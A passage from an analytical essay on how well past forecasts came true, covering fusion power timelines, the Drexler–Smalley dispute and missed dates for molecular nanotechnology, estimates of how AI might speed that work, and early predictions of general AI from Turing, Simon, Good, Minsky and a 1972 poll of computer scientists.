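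Money was probably not the only obstacle. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at pellets of fuel, had a separate, more generous budget from the defence side of the Department of Energy. Dean reported in 2004 that it aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. In December 2022, about 12 years late, it first released more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the target. A fusion project can therefore miss its date by a decade even after the government pays for the machine. Lasers and tokamaks face different problems, though, so this delay doesn't show how late a fully funded tokamak would have been.

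Private investment in fusion has since reached $14.24 billion over six years, including a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building a tokamak called SPARC. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) acknowledges that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy so far and predicts that SPARC will be next. The Czech article *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* from volny.centrum.cz gives target dates of 2027 for SPARC and the first half of the 2030s for a CFS power station. Another company, Helion Energy, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

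The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarised a sceptical *Financial Times* report in *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*. No fusion experiment has produced more electricity than it consumes. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, said that connecting a fusion power station to the grid would "never happen" in the next five to ten years. Experts and companies also disagree about whether selling the electricity would make commercial sense. Helion's 2028 target contradicts Bécoulet's forecast, and at least one of the two will soon be tested.

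### Definitions that change

Several events in the history of fusion could count as success. Dean defines "scientific breakeven" as the point at which fusion releases about as much energy as was used to heat the fuel, and he thinks three large tokamaks came close to it. The 2022 result counted only the laser energy that reached the target, although the lasers had drawn more than a hundred times as much from the grid. A power station has to cover all of its own electricity use and have enough left to sell. A forecast of "net energy" could therefore have come true in 2022 or still be unfulfilled, depending on which energy inputs the forecaster counted.

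The word "nanotechnology" changed its meaning. Drexler helped popularise it in the 1980s for machinery that builds with atomic precision. By his account, researchers already working on small particles, thin coatings and advanced transistors found that their work attracted much more interest when they called it nanotechnology. After the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, people in government and industry projected a trillion-dollar market within ten years. Sales of coatings and computer chips could have met that forecast without any progress towards a molecular assembler.

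Such changes make old forecasts hard to grade and new ones hard to combine. If one expert gives a date for medicines in nanometre-sized capsules and another for cell-repair machines, the average of the two dates is not a forecast for either technology.

### What forecasters gain from a date

A forecaster may benefit from giving a particular date, whatever the evidence for it. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a common explanation for why people so often predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. A date in that range is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's current career. An honest tendency to think of anything difficult but possible as about 20 years away could also produce this cluster of dates.

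Fusion provides more direct evidence that dates affect funding. Rowberg reports that in 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it might demonstrate scientific feasibility by 1980 if it had enough money. In response, Congress gave the programme more than the administration had requested. In the 1980s the Department of Energy told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg thinks the realisation that it would take decades was a turning point, after which budgets started to fall and Congress stopped mentioning target dates. Energy had also become a less urgent political issue, so the distant date wasn't the only reason for the cuts. Still, a research manager could reasonably have concluded that distant dates hurt budgets.

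Newspapers also benefit from exciting forecasts. *Nuclear Fusion*, a book chapter subtitled "Boundless Optimism and Limited Energy", opens with a 1978 *Washington Post* front page announcing a major advance. A government expert said it "could lead" to the first practical fusion reactors, which made an exciting story without committing the expert to a claim that could prove false. Antena 3 reported that people in the industry warned in 2026 that companies were making far too optimistic claims about how cheap their electricity would be as competition for money intensified.

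Incentives can also make forecasters too pessimistic. Drexler argues that the leaders of the new nanotechnology programmes dismissed his proposals partly because their programmes couldn't deliver what the public expected and they wanted to calm fears of self-replicating machines. He was defending his own work, so his account of their motives may be biased. But scientists offering a modest product do have a reason to call a more ambitious one impossible.

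### Physical limits and dates

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that engineers can calculate the limits that physical law places on a technology, but not when someone will develop it. In the anniversary edition, he suggested that the book was still selling because it "explores consequences of physics and broad principles", while other books follow current technologies and trends.

Drexler later estimated that molecular machinery could remove 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and compress it for storage, using several terawatts of power for ten years. Solar panels covering a square about 200 kilometres on each side could supply the power. The energy needed depends on thermodynamics and the efficiency of the machinery, so the estimate would be much the same whether the machines arrived in 2050 or 2250.

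Fusion supports his distinction between limits and dates. Physicists have known for decades roughly how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long it must stay that way, and the sun and the hydrogen bomb show that fusion releases energy. In 1999 a task force reporting to the US energy secretary concluded that the main scientific question about a fusion power station "can and will be solved". Dean quotes the task force as saying that the timing would depend on scientists' creativity, management skill, funding and international cooperation. The physics of hot fuel doesn't determine any of these.

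A calculated limit is still useful to a forecaster. If a proposed machine would break a physical law, it will never be built. A limit can also show that an existing trend must end, as when Moore noticed in 1975 that memory designs had almost no wasted space left. But knowing that a machine is within the limits doesn't tell a forecaster when it will arrive. Becquerel showed in 1839 that light could produce a current, and a practical solar cell took another 115 years.

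The limit can also be difficult to calculate. In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewed Drexler's technical proposals for molecular manufacturing. Drexler quotes its conclusion that properties such as error rates, speed and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". He welcomed this as an informed judgement, but it weakens the claim that the limits of unbuilt machines are easy to know. A complicated machine's performance depends on its design and how its parts fail, as well as on physical law.

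Drexler didn't always separate what a technology could do from when it would arrive. In the same 2006 letter he wrote that molecular manufacturing might arrive "sooner than most would expect", because DNA technology and microelectronics had improved more than a billionfold in 50 years and he expected molecular manufacturing to develop in a similar way. This argument from trends in other technologies might be right, but his calculations of what molecular machines could do don't support it.

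### Experts who thought a technology was far away

So far, most of the wrong forecasts for fusion and gene therapy have been too early. Experts have also predicted dates that were too late. In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. Wright said the experience had made him distrust himself and avoid predictions ever since.

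The brothers had a disappointing season with their gliders in 1901. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes themselves, instead of relying on other people's figures. Wright probably knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, but he didn't know how much those measurements would help.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake about atomic energy. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Soon after reading a newspaper report of the speech, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases particles that split others. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium in 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, nine years after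 Rutherford's speech.

Rutherford hadn't given a date, and he was right about the method he knew, since firing particles at atoms one by one used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to dismiss the whole goal because that method failed. He would have found it very hard to date the alternative, which depended on an idea Szilard hadn't yet had and a reaction nobody had yet identified.

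We can't judge from these two stories how often experts are too cautious, because people repeat them for their famous experts and spectacular errors. Wright's story also depends on his own memory of a private remark, which he told seven years later, when success had made it a good story. Some examples have even less support. Armstrong and Sotala open a section of their paper with an unnamed Boeing engineer's claim that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than one that held ten people, but give no source.

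Cautious forecasts that turn out to be right attract much less attention. When W. French Anderson said in 1997 that revolutionary gene therapy was decades away, he was closer to the truth than the newspaper that had promised it "in the Nineties", but his remark isn't famous. To compare the two kinds of error fairly, a researcher would need forecasts chosen without knowledge of their outcomes, including forecasts of technologies that still haven't arrived. Mullins's study is closer to this than a list of famous quotations, although it could measure timing errors only for events that had already happened.

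## What happened to the dates given for nanorobots?

Nobody has built a molecular assembler or a cell-repair machine, although many of the dates people predicted for them have passed. Drexler himself gave some of those dates.

### Dates from 1986 to 1999

When Drexler's *Engines of Creation* came out in 1986, reviewers disagreed about how long its machines would take to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in *Technology Review*, agreed with Drexler's estimate of less than fifty years. A *New York Times* reviewer expected "a long time", because evolution had needed about two billion years to get from the proteins of the earliest cells to anything as complex as a nerve cell. The fifty years end in 2036, so Moravec's forecast is still open.

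On 26 June 1992, Drexler testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Al Gore, asked what advances to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology received the kind of support biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would overcome a whole series of challenges. But people always asked him for a date, so he had an answer ready. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* quotes it as "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications."

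The fifteen years ended in 2007 without any such applications. The size of the error depends on what Drexler meant by "would not be surprising". If he meant a 20% chance, his Brier penalty is 0.04, and if he meant 60%, it is 0.36. He may also have assumed the funding in Gore's question, which never came. Creative Loafing quotes Gore as hoping for benefits "if we find the resources and political will".

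In 1993 Drexler extended the trend in miniaturisation to predict "remarkable results around 2015" (*Wired*, archived by Elon University). He expected the parts of a computer to be the size of molecules, and a million of the supercomputers of the time to fit in a pocket. But transistors still contained tens of thousands of atoms in 2022, according to *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022).

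In 1995, five experts interviewed by *Wired* predicted a molecular assembler between 2000 and 2025, with a mean of 2011, nanocomputers between 2010 and 2100, and cell repair between 2010 and 2050. Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* later reported that practical applications "remain scarce". In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He noted that Drexler had been saying about 2015, but suspected that the timetable had sped up.

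All five of the *Wired* panel's dates for assemblers have passed. This is better evidence of optimism than a set of failed forecasts gathered from different people, which would leave out more cautious forecasts that haven't expired yet. But five people picked by a technology magazine may not have been typical of scientists. Kurt Mislow, a Princeton chemist, told Ed Regis, who wrote a book about Drexler and his critics, that nanotechnology was "like science fiction". People who shared that view had little reason to offer a date.

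### Whether the five experts meant the same thing

The word "assembler" had no agreed meaning. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an assembler as a general-purpose, programmable manufacturing device that can copy itself. In 2003, Drexler described it as a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. A machine could do this without copying itself or making more than one product.

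The panel's dates suggest that at least one member had a modest assembler in mind. Nobody put the assembler later than 2025, so whoever put nanocomputers in 2100 expected them at least 75 years after it. That gap would be strange if the assembler could build almost anything, so this expert either meant a much more limited machine or had an extremely demanding idea of a nanocomputer. The expert who chose 2050 for cell repair also allowed at least 25 years after the assembler, but designing a machine to work safely inside a cell could easily take that long.

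A molecular arm built by a British team is at most a partial success. Driven by changes in acidity, it picks up a smaller molecule, carries it from one fixed position to another and releases it. The chemistry is impressive, but the arm doesn't build anything, so it falls short even of Drexler's wording. The mean of 2011 is best read as an average of five answers to slightly different questions. All five dates were too early on any definition that includes making useful products.

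### Dates since 2000

Futurists continued to forecast medical nanorobots. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil told Congress that a "rapidly growing ability to manipulate matter and energy at ever smaller scales" promised to transform medicine and other fields. An essay on his website, *Nanotechnology: What Will It Mean?*, puts fleets of medical nanobots that could eliminate cancer and even old age "a few decades" away. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil forecast that medical nanorobots that maintain and repair cells would arrive in the 2030s.

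That forecast can still come true, but a trend towards smaller devices is weak support for it. Transistor size measures how finely a factory can pattern a surface. A cell-repair machine would also have to find the right cell, recognise the damage and mend it without provoking the immune system. There is no falling cost curve for any of these tasks.

The field's own roadmap was more cautious. Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (2008) says more than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders worked on it for three years. The roadmap's executive summary, in Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), acknowledges "strong differences of opinion" about how rapidly atomic precision will spread to more materials and products. Its clearest deadline is for computing, where it claims that continuing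 Moore's law would require atomic precision, "probably in the next 15 years or less". This was a requirement rather than a prediction, like the "red bricks" in the semiconductor roadmaps, and fifteen years later chipmakers were still moving atoms in bulk.

The roadmap's list of recommended research is more informative than its deadline, because it shows which basic tools were still needed fifteen years after Drexler's Senate testimony. Its editors, who were Drexler's colleagues, wanted stable, reproducible microscope tips, tools that could sense whether they had picked up a molecule, and positioning systems accurate to less than 0.1 nanometres.

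The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, published a timetable. Its members planned to make prototype tools that could place carbon on diamond, then to build complex structures under program control, and then to run many such tools in parallel. They expected to finish these three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but they haven't completed the first stage.

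In 2015, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three scientists interviewed about timing thought it was further away. In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson had guessed that something similar would take roughly 100 to 300 years.

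| Forecast | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1992: large-scale applications "would not be surprising" | 2007 | Did not happen |
| Drexler, 1993: computer parts of molecular size | About 2015 | Did not happen |
| *Wired* panel, 1995: molecular assembler | 2000 to 2025 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: molecular nanotechnology | 2010 | Did not happen |
| Nanofactory Collaboration: parallel assembly | 2023 | Did not happen |
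| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015: APM, with funding and agreement | 2025 | Conditions not met |
| Nanofactory Collaboration: commercial nanofactories | 2030 | Open, very unlikely |
| Kurzweil, 2024: medical nanorobots | 2030s | Open |
| Hanson, 2013: rough equivalent of advanced nanotechnology | 2113 to 2313 | Open |

Drexler's predicted dates moved later. In 1992 he spoke of fifteen years, in the mid-1990s of about twenty, and in 2015 of ten with the right support. The predicted wait hardly shrank in 23 years, much as with fusion. But his 2015 estimate was explicitly conditional on support, so he could consistently say that the ten years had never begun.

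### The dispute over whether assemblers are possible

All these dates assume that the machines can exist. The best-known argument about this was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced their exchange of four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

Smalley had once admired Drexler, and in 1993 he was giving Drexler's books to the governors of his university. He hoped to use a pair of carbon tubes as "nanofingers" that would pick up atoms as chopsticks pick up food. By 2001 he had decided that such fingers could never build things atom by atom. His "fat fingers" objection was that the fingers are made of atoms too, so there isn't room for all the fingers needed to control a reaction. His "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would bond to the fingers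 and would not come off.

Drexler replied that his assemblers would bring together whole reactive molecules, in which bonds hold the atoms in place. He said he had never proposed fingers to grip each atom. Enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without doing so.

Smalley used this comparison to argue that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water and can't make anything that is unstable in it. Living things make wood and bone, but not crystals of silicon, steel or titanium. If assemblers work without water, they need a kind of chemistry that he said had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

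Drexler chose the dry option, describing factories with conveyors and positioning arms, and no enzymes or free-roaming robots. In ordinary chemistry, molecules move randomly through a liquid until they collide, and chemists rely on differences in reactivity to get the product they want. In his scheme, a machine would control which molecules meet, and where, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemical groups built into the machine next to the reaction site would do much of what water does around an enzyme. He calculated that, for suitably chosen molecules, each device could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose a different product to make.

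This last point became the centre of the dispute. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. During a reaction, many atoms have to move in a coordinated way, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He believed the reactions that would work reliably would make up "a very, very short list". He also took Drexler's failure to give a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea couldn't work. That doesn't follow, because someone can be right that a machine is possible without knowing how to build it.

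Smalley's original objection was therefore aimed at a design that Drexler didn't defend, but his later one was serious. Experiments would have to show whether there are enough reliable reactions to make useful products, and neither man had those results. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange was conclusive. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, made a related complaint to Regis, that the word "assembler" just named something nobody knew how to do. When asked whether the machines would work if somebody built them, he answered, "Maybe."

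Two official reviews reached different conclusions. The National Research Council's 2006 committee had doubts about predicting performance, but it identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations and recommended funding experiments. A Royal Society report found "no evidence of the possibility" of such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. According to Open Philanthropy, that report spent only two pages on the subject and seemed to be about Drexler's earlier assemblers, not atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

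Drexler ended his first letter with Smalley's remark that when scientists say something is possible, they are probably underestimating how long it will take, and when they say it is impossible, they are probably wrong. So far, Drexler has underestimated how long nanorobots would take, as the first half of the remark predicts, and nobody has tested the second half.

### Moving single atoms

In 1989, researchers at an IBM laboratory in California used the extremely sharp tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, held just above a surface, to drag 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". Within months other researchers were writing words and drawing pictures with atoms and molecules. Drexler's supporters reasonably took this as an answer to critics who had argued that nobody could hold an atom in place.

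Since then, researchers have mostly pushed, pulled and slid atoms across surfaces. It is much harder to pick up an atom and reliably put it down again. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with these microscopes, pointed out 33 years after the IBM result was published that nobody had used one to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

The technique has a specialised use in quantum computing. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a processor with 11 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, based on phosphorus atoms in silicon. Researchers make such devices by using the microscope to strip hydrogen atoms from chosen spots on a silicon surface, where phosphorus from a gas then settles. This places atoms very accurately, but it produces a pattern in a crystal rather than a machine with moving parts.

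### Why work on diamond stalled

The Nanofactory Collaboration wanted to build with diamond because most other materials are too floppy to make good machine parts at the nanoscale. Its method was mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by pressing molecules together in a chosen position. Most of its members worked on theory.

One of their simulations shows why a simple step is difficult. A tool holds a pair of carbon atoms attached to two germanium atoms. The operator lowers the tool until the pair also bonds to a diamond surface, then pulls the tool away, hoping to leave the carbon behind. Lowering the tool is easy because the new bonds release about 3 electronvolts of energy. Pulling it away takes about 5 electronvolts, more than breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms. A machine could supply that energy, but it can't control which bonds break, and the carbon would have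 lower energy if it came back up with the tool.

In the simulation, the germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. The collaboration later reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, so the result depended heavily on the method of calculation. The tools also tended to react with each other, which would be a problem in a factory full of them. This resembles, on a small scale, the stickiness that worried Smalley, although it arises with whole molecules as well as with fingers.

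Moriarty, who had criticised the proposals in a 2004 debate, agreed to try the experiments. His team began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurred images. On silicon, a researcher can often repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Flat, clean diamond surfaces were also much more difficult to prepare than silicon ones.

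The team moved to silicon and used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. It never tested the carbon tool, and the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. The project therefore left open whether the tool would have worked, but it shows that a research programme can stop at a step the theorists didn't include in their calculations.

### DNA robots and designed proteins

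DNA has been easier to work with because it assembles itself. Scientific American's *How far are we from realizing practical benefits from nanotechnology?* reports that researchers at New York University used branched DNA to build a cube and a more complicated solid, a truncated octahedron. By 2007, according to the roadmap, there were DNA frameworks of about a million atoms, with many distinct sites where other molecules could attach.

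Some of these structures now carry out simple programmed tasks. In 2018 Chinese and American researchers reported a DNA robot that attacks tumours in mice. It is a sheet of DNA rolled into a tube around a blood-clotting enzyme. DNA fasteners keep the tube shut until they bind to a protein found on the blood vessels of tumours. The tube then opens, and the enzyme causes a clot that cuts off the tumour's blood supply. In 2024 a Swedish team reported another device that slowed tumour growth in mice. It exposes a cell-killing pattern of molecules only in acidic surroundings, which are common in tumours.

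These devices are nanorobots in the broad sense, so a forecast of "medical nanorobots in animals by 2020" would have been right. But each one carries out roughly one instruction. Releasing a drug in the right place is much easier than inspecting and repairing a cell, and none of these devices has become an approved treatment for people.

Protein design has advanced further. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades, researchers could order any chain but struggled to predict how it would fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI system, solved much of that problem, while David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed ways to design new proteins. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators. In 2025, his group described new computer-designed enzymes that break a common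 type of chemical bond through a multi-step reaction.

This is relevant to Drexler because his preferred route, first described in 1981, starts with proteins. Engineers would design protein machines that work in water, use these to make sturdier machines from other materials, and eventually build machines that work dry. Proponents often call this the "soft path", as opposed to the "hard path" of placing atoms with microscopes. One version, described in Works in Progress, would be a molecular 3D printer with a frame and moving parts made of DNA. The neuroscientist and engineer Adam Marblestone is among its supporters.

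Designed enzymes make the start of the soft path look more practical than it did in 2003, but they don't resolve Smalley's dilemma, because they work in water. In 2022, Snodin noted in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* that nobody had yet used a protein structure to position molecules for assembly, which is perhaps the first step. Richard Jones, a physicist who also prefers the soft path, doubted that soft machines could ever lead to hard ones.

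### Difficulty or lack of money

Drexler attributes the delay to hardly anyone trying. In his 2003 letters he argued that molecular manufacturing needs a coordinated engineering effort, as building any large machine does, and that separate science projects would not amount to such an effort. He blamed slow progress in the United States on the "dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing was impossible.

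The funding record partly supports him. Early plans for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative described building large structures "atom by atom". The programme's later definition of nanotechnology, the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, also covered powders and coatings. The initiative's 2015 budget was more than $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on APM. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. Each year's share of that would be about 1% of the initiative's yearly budget. Snodin guessed that by 2022 sponsors were spending $10 million to $100 million a year on work fairly well targeted at advanced nanotechnology. Most of it went to the hard path, which he considered less promising.

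Jones nevertheless thought that progress had been slow mainly because the science is difficult. The evidence comes from neighbouring fields that did have money. Thousands of researchers have used scanning probe microscopes since the 1980s, and drug companies have had strong reasons to pay for protein engineering. If placing molecules one by one had been only a small step beyond what these people could already do, somebody would probably have done it by accident or out of curiosity.

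Moriarty's ten months of work on diamond fit both explanations. He had a grant and a skilled team, but a practical problem with microscope tips stopped them. However, another group eventually imaged the diamond surface in atomic detail, so with several teams and more time the collaboration might have got past this obstacle and moved on to the next one.

The two explanations are also linked. Funders hesitate because the early steps are hard and have few buyers, and the steps stay hard because few people work on them. According to Reason, Drexler had instead argued that the technology was almost unavoidable, because there were several routes to assemblers, with rewards at every step. Protein engineers did find such rewards in medicine, but these gave them little reason to continue towards factories that work in a vacuum.

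More funding would probably have brought some milestones forward, but it would have been much less likely to deliver large-scale applications by 2007, since the roadmap team still lacked reliable tips that year. Nobody can test this directly because no government has paid for the kind of programme Drexler wanted.

### Snodin's estimates and their dependence on AI

Snodin's 2022 guesses are unusual because he showed how he arrived at some of them. He gave a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, a median arrival date of 2110 if it is, and a 4–5% chance that it will arrive by 2040. He also gave a 1–2% chance that it will arrive by then without transformative AI coming first. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

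The difference between the last two figures is the chance that transformative AI arrives first and then helps to produce the nanotechnology, all by 2040. Snodin multiplied three guesses:

$$0.16 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 0.03$$

The 16% is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the 50% is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and the 40% is the chance that it is developed before 2040 if both conditions hold. Multiplying the three gives about 3%, and adding the 1–2% brings the total to 4–5%.

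About two-thirds of Snodin's forecast for nanorobots therefore depends on AI. His numbers imply a 20% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 if transformative AI arrives before then ($0.5 \times 0.4$), and about a 1–2% chance if it doesn't.

The estimate is also sensitive to each guess. If the chance that the technology is possible were 20%, the low end of his range, the AI part would fall to about 1.3%. At 70% it would rise to 4.5%. Someone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040 and kept his other numbers would get 10% for the AI part alone. They should probably also raise the 40%, because an earlier AI would have more years to help.

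Even the median of 2110 depends on progress speeding up. Snodin guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At that pace, the rest would take 315 years, until about 2337. To finish by 2110, they would have to progress three or four times as fast, on average, as they have so far. He didn't say how much of the speedup he expected from AI, only that his median interacts "pretty strongly" with his expectations for it. Advanced nanotechnology is also a broader and easier target than APM.

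### Could AI shorten the work?

AI has already sped up protein design, and Snodin thought that increasingly powerful AI might bring surprisingly fast progress even if it was not transformative. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to classify microscope images, repair tips and position atoms. His diamond experiments failed because of problems with tip repair, so machine learning could remove an obstacle.

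But protein design had advantages that mechanosynthesis lacks. AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined experimentally over about fifty years. A designer can also order the DNA for a new protein, have bacteria produce the protein, and then test it, all within weeks. Nobody has a comparable collection of successful and failed attempts to place molecules on a surface, and each new attempt requires a prepared sample, a very good vacuum and a working tip.

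Simulation can replace only some experiments. The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations, and a good simulation can still take days or weeks on a large computer. The germanium tool failed most of the time in one of the two simulations and never in the other. A faster computer could have produced both results sooner, but finding out which was right would have required an experiment.

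A simple calculation shows how much slow experiments matter. Suppose a share $f$ of the remaining work is design and calculation, and AI makes that part $s$ times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The new duration, as a fraction of the old one, is

$$(1 - f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

If half of a 90-year programme is design and half is experiments, and AI makes design ten times faster, the programme still takes about 50 years. Even if design took no time, the experiments would take 45. For the programme to finish in ten years, AI would also have to make the experiments at least four and a half times faster.

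Robots could run many experiments at once, and better designs could reduce the number needed. Some people who expect there to be millions of AI systems more capable than any human think these systems could build powerful nanotechnology within a few years, with people doing the physical work if necessary. Sceptics reply that an automated laboratory is a large engineering project, and that people would have to build the first ones at human speed. The disagreement is mostly about how many experiments the work needs, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

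AI could also change which kind of nanorobot gets built. If it greatly improves protein and DNA machines, medicine may get useful nanorobots that work in water and look nothing like Drexler's factories. Some forecasts of medical nanorobots would then come true, even though the forecasts of assemblers would still be wrong.

Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought a sudden leap to dangerous APM was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government developed it in secret. Snodin also expected years of visible work first, with companies and universities competing much as they do in AI, unless AI greatly sped up research. As of 2026, no such industry exists for molecular assemblers. For the next few years, that absence is stronger evidence than any of the published dates, and it suggests that assemblers are unlikely to arrive in that time unless AI changes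 the pace.

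## What happened to the dates given for general AI?

Snodin's forecast for nanotechnology relied on a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Forecasts of general AI go back to 1950. Several of the field's pioneers gave dates that were decades too early, but AI has often passed particular tests sooner than more recent forecasters expected.

### Dates from 1950 to 1970

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game", now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. This forecast was unusually easy to score because it had a deadline of about 2000 and a criterion that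 anyone could check.

The best evidence of a computer meeting that criterion came about 25 years late. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes live chats in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, to be the human 73% of the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure was 56%. Both did much worse without instructions to adopt a persona, but Turing thought such tricks were fair. He had required a computer to fool people only 30% of the time, so an earlier program might have qualified before anyone tested it carefully. His prediction about storage was further off. He expected the computer to store about a billion binary digits, but Llama's 405 billion parameters take up more than a thousand times as much.

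Turing also gave a much later date, for a version of the game with no questions barred. He told BBC listeners in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance at it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. If the recent chats count as free questioning, that forecast was too pessimistic by at least 27 years, although his forecast for the other version had been too optimistic.

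Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. The winning machine could do very little except play chess. Some early researchers had expected a chess program to bring general AI within reach, because they believed that whatever made a great chess player was the core of human intelligence.

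Simon's best-known forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of the early predictions in context for *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, doubts that Simon meant general AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines do every job better. Simon's sentence still describes a machine that could do any job by 1980, and no such machine existed by then.

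In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. This assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 his date was 1978, at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. In 11 years his central date had moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994, and the machine hadn't appeared by the end of any of his ranges.

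In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky expected a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. This is perhaps the most embarrassing forecast of the period, but Minsky may never have made it. He denied it as soon as the article appeared and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, whom Darrach had also interviewed, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

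The denial is credible, but it doesn't show what Minsky believed in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that general AI would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no similar remark by McCarthy from before 1977, and no report of Minsky endorsing it from before 1981. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was much too optimistic.

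### What computer scientists expected in 1972

Other researchers were more cautious. The *Michie Survey* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Respondents estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported the poll in 1973. Firschein (1973), which described machines as "still remote" from human thought, tabulated the answers. About 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

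In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) pointed out that almost three-quarters of these answers had not yet proved wrong. That has changed, because the 50 years ended in 2022. Unless general AI had arrived by then, which few people would claim, 59% of the respondents expected it too soon. The other 42% were right that it would take more than 50 years, although the poll can't show how much longer they expected. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

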